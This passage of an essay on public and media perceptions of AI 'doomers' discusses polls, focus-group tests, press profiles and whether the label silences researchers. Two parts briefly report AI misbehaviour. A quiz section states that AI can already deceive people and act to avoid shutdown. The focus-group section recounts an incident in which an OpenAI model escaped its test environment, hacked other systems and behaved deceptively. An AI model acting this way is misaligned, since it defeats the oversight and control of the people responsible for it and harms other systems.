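The survey also reports that knowledgeable people worry more. Respondents who did well on a quiz about what AI can already do were much more likely than those who did badly to call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% against 48%). But "yes" was the correct answer to the quiz questions about whether AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People inclined to fear AI would tend to answer yes, so the quiz partly measured worry. People who described themselves as advanced or expert were,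 if anything, more favourable to developing AI.

Another result suggests caution about the whole set of questions. About 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant that the risk is imaginary, but others probably misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes that AI is not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A professor's warning may therefore work well with some listeners and badly with others, even if they start out equally worried.

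### Messengers and events

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The first script argued for taking catastrophe seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't, according to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

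For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings of danger that had looked like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them, although the incident also reminded them of *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

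This suggests that people are persuaded more by what AI has done than by what a famous person fears. The evidence isn't strong, because focus groups are small and Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, the new version admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which alone might have made it more convincing. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates of regulation may not need to persuade the public that everyone could die.

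Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested messages. Existential risk did worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best.

People who choose to hear the full argument respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. After the event, the median estimate was 70%, assuming that AI development went unimpeded.

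A critic might say that the book only persuades people who don't know the counterarguments, while a defender could answer that experts had already heard its arguments and had little reason to change their minds. The figures fit both explanations. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and nobody checked whether the newcomers were still alarmed a month later. But the results show that a very dark forecast doesn't automatically make an audience dismiss the forecaster.

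It is less clear how people judge former employees such as Coxon, who know the companies from inside, as the executives do, but have given up a salary to speak. Pollsters could easily ask about them separately.

### Clever but cold

Older psychology research suggests that people may respect gloomy people more but like them less. In a 1983 study called "Brilliant but Cruel", Teresa Amabile asked participants to judge book reviewers from excerpts of their reviews. Participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent and competent than the positive ones, but less kind. Pinker similarly says that people take prophets of doom more seriously than they should.

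Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree found in 2014 that Americans regard scientists as competent but not especially warm. They argued that people respect scientists but don't necessarily trust them, because trust depends partly on whether someone seems to mean well. A scientist who makes a frightening forecast might then seem cold because of both the profession and the message.

Predicting extinction differs a lot from panning a novel, though. A reviewer loses nothing if the book is bad, but someone who warns of extinction expects to die with everyone else, and so may come across as caring about the audience. The tone of the warning presumably matters too.

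None of the polls described here used the word "doomer", so they can't show whether the label damages anyone's credibility. An inexpensive experiment could settle this. Participants would all read the same short interview with an AI researcher, introduced to half of them as an "AI safety researcher" and to the other half as an "AI doomer", and then rate how competent, kind and trustworthy she seemed. They should also estimate how likely she thinks extinction is. If readers of the "doomer" version guess 90% when she has said 10%, the label is misleading them about her forecast as well as her character.

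### How journalists have drawn them

Most people have never met anyone who studies extinction risk, so they learn about these researchers largely from the press. *The New Yorker* has published two long articles about them, nine years apart. In "The Doomsday Invention" (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian profiled Nick Bostrom after the success of *Superintelligence*. The article is mainly about ideas. It covers the book's argument, Bostrom's youthful enthusiasm for using technology to transcend human limits, and the many AI researchers who found his views implausible. Khatchadourian calls the book analytical but "punctuated by moments of messianic urgency", a comment on its tone rather than on whether Bostrom is right.

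Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" (2024) pays more attention to how people live. It opens in the Berkeley home of Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, and mentions air purifiers, non-perishable food in the pantry and a machine for lab-quality virus tests. Marantz also explains the arguments and spends time with accelerationists. But readers are likely to remember the pantry, even though they learn little about AI from it and Californian officials advise everyone to store food in case of an earthquake.

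Marantz has a good reason for his approach, since the people he met share houses, parties and friends, which bears on whether they reached their forecasts independently. But Grace's surveys are the best evidence that worry about AI extends far beyond her friends, and a description of her home can easily leave readers with the opposite impression.

In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published "The AI doomers feel undeterred" by Garrison Lovely, whose interviews also appeared in his newsletter Obsolete. The article quotes its subjects at length, mostly on timelines, policy and evidence, and identifies them by their credentials, which include a Turing Award and a seat on OpenAI's board. The headline calls them doomers, though Lovely notes that many of them would call themselves advocates of AI safety rather than doomsayers.

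By spring 2026 reporters had become interested in campaigners' spending and the size of their audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a campaign group, had begun to pay popular YouTubers. The videos on its own channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". Over half of Americans had already told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity, so the gap may be in how much people think about the danger and what they believe they can do about it.

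Coverage of Coxon that autumn reflected all of these interests but gave a lot of space to his career and motives. The people portrayed as doomsayers have mostly objected to the label without retracting their forecasts. Bostrom's objection was about his temperament, and Coxon's was that chief executives say the same things.

### Does the label keep people quiet?

Some people may hide what they think if the word "doomer" makes them look foolish. The organisers of the 2023 Statement on AI Risk believed this was happening. They wrote in their introduction that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they meant a very short statement to overcome this. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many others expressed similar concerns in private.

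Hundreds of experts then signed, which supports Hendrycks's view. Before that, each worried researcher could hear nobody else speaking and conclude that they would be alone if they spoke. Coxon's claim that executives played down their fears to the press suggests that some people stayed cautious even after 2023.

It is harder to show that people keep quiet because of the label, since they may have reasons unrelated to it. An executive may want to avoid frightening customers or inviting regulation, and an employee may fear losing a job. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. A scientist may feel that a guess about extinction does not meet the standard of evidence they would expect in a paper.

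Officials have changed their vocabulary. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, citing its focus on crime and national security, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. Britain gave a different reason, but "safety" had become an awkward word for governments that wanted to seem enthusiastic about AI. An official who avoids the word may still give an alarming forecast, as Lina Khan did.

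Social pressure can also lead people to overstate their P(doom). *Some reasons to not say doomer* warns that "doomer" could become an identity, and where that happens, a low estimate can be embarrassing. So it isn't safe to assume that everyone's private estimate is higher than their public one.

A good way to test whether the label "doomer" silences AI researchers would be to ask for their estimates of extinction risk twice, first anonymously and then for publication under their names. If it does, the named estimates should be lower, particularly where colleagues use the word as an insult. The survey would also need to count researchers who refuse to be named, since they may be the most worried.

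### The doomer and the typical worrier

In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirming that people could control it. Of that group, 55% were women and 45% were aged 55 or over. More than half said they knew nothing about AI or had only a basic understanding of it, and 27% had never used an AI tool. These adults differ from the small group of clever young men in Berkeley that press portraits and jokes about doomers suggest. Two-thirds of the 16% who were happy for development to continue as usual, or faster, were men.

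The image is also out of date for AI researchers, although the evidence is mixed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them and complained that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats. Karanam, a member of the team, contrasted headlines about "doomers" with the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered her title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This needn't contradict Grace's surveys, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

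Opinion among researchers may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing down is the policy that critics most often associate with doomers, though people can support it without expecting extinction.

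The image does fit in how seriously the people in the portraits take the danger. They are unusual less for fearing extinction than for arranging their lives around it. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, while most Americans who tell a pollster that AI may destroy humanity live much as before and vote on other issues.
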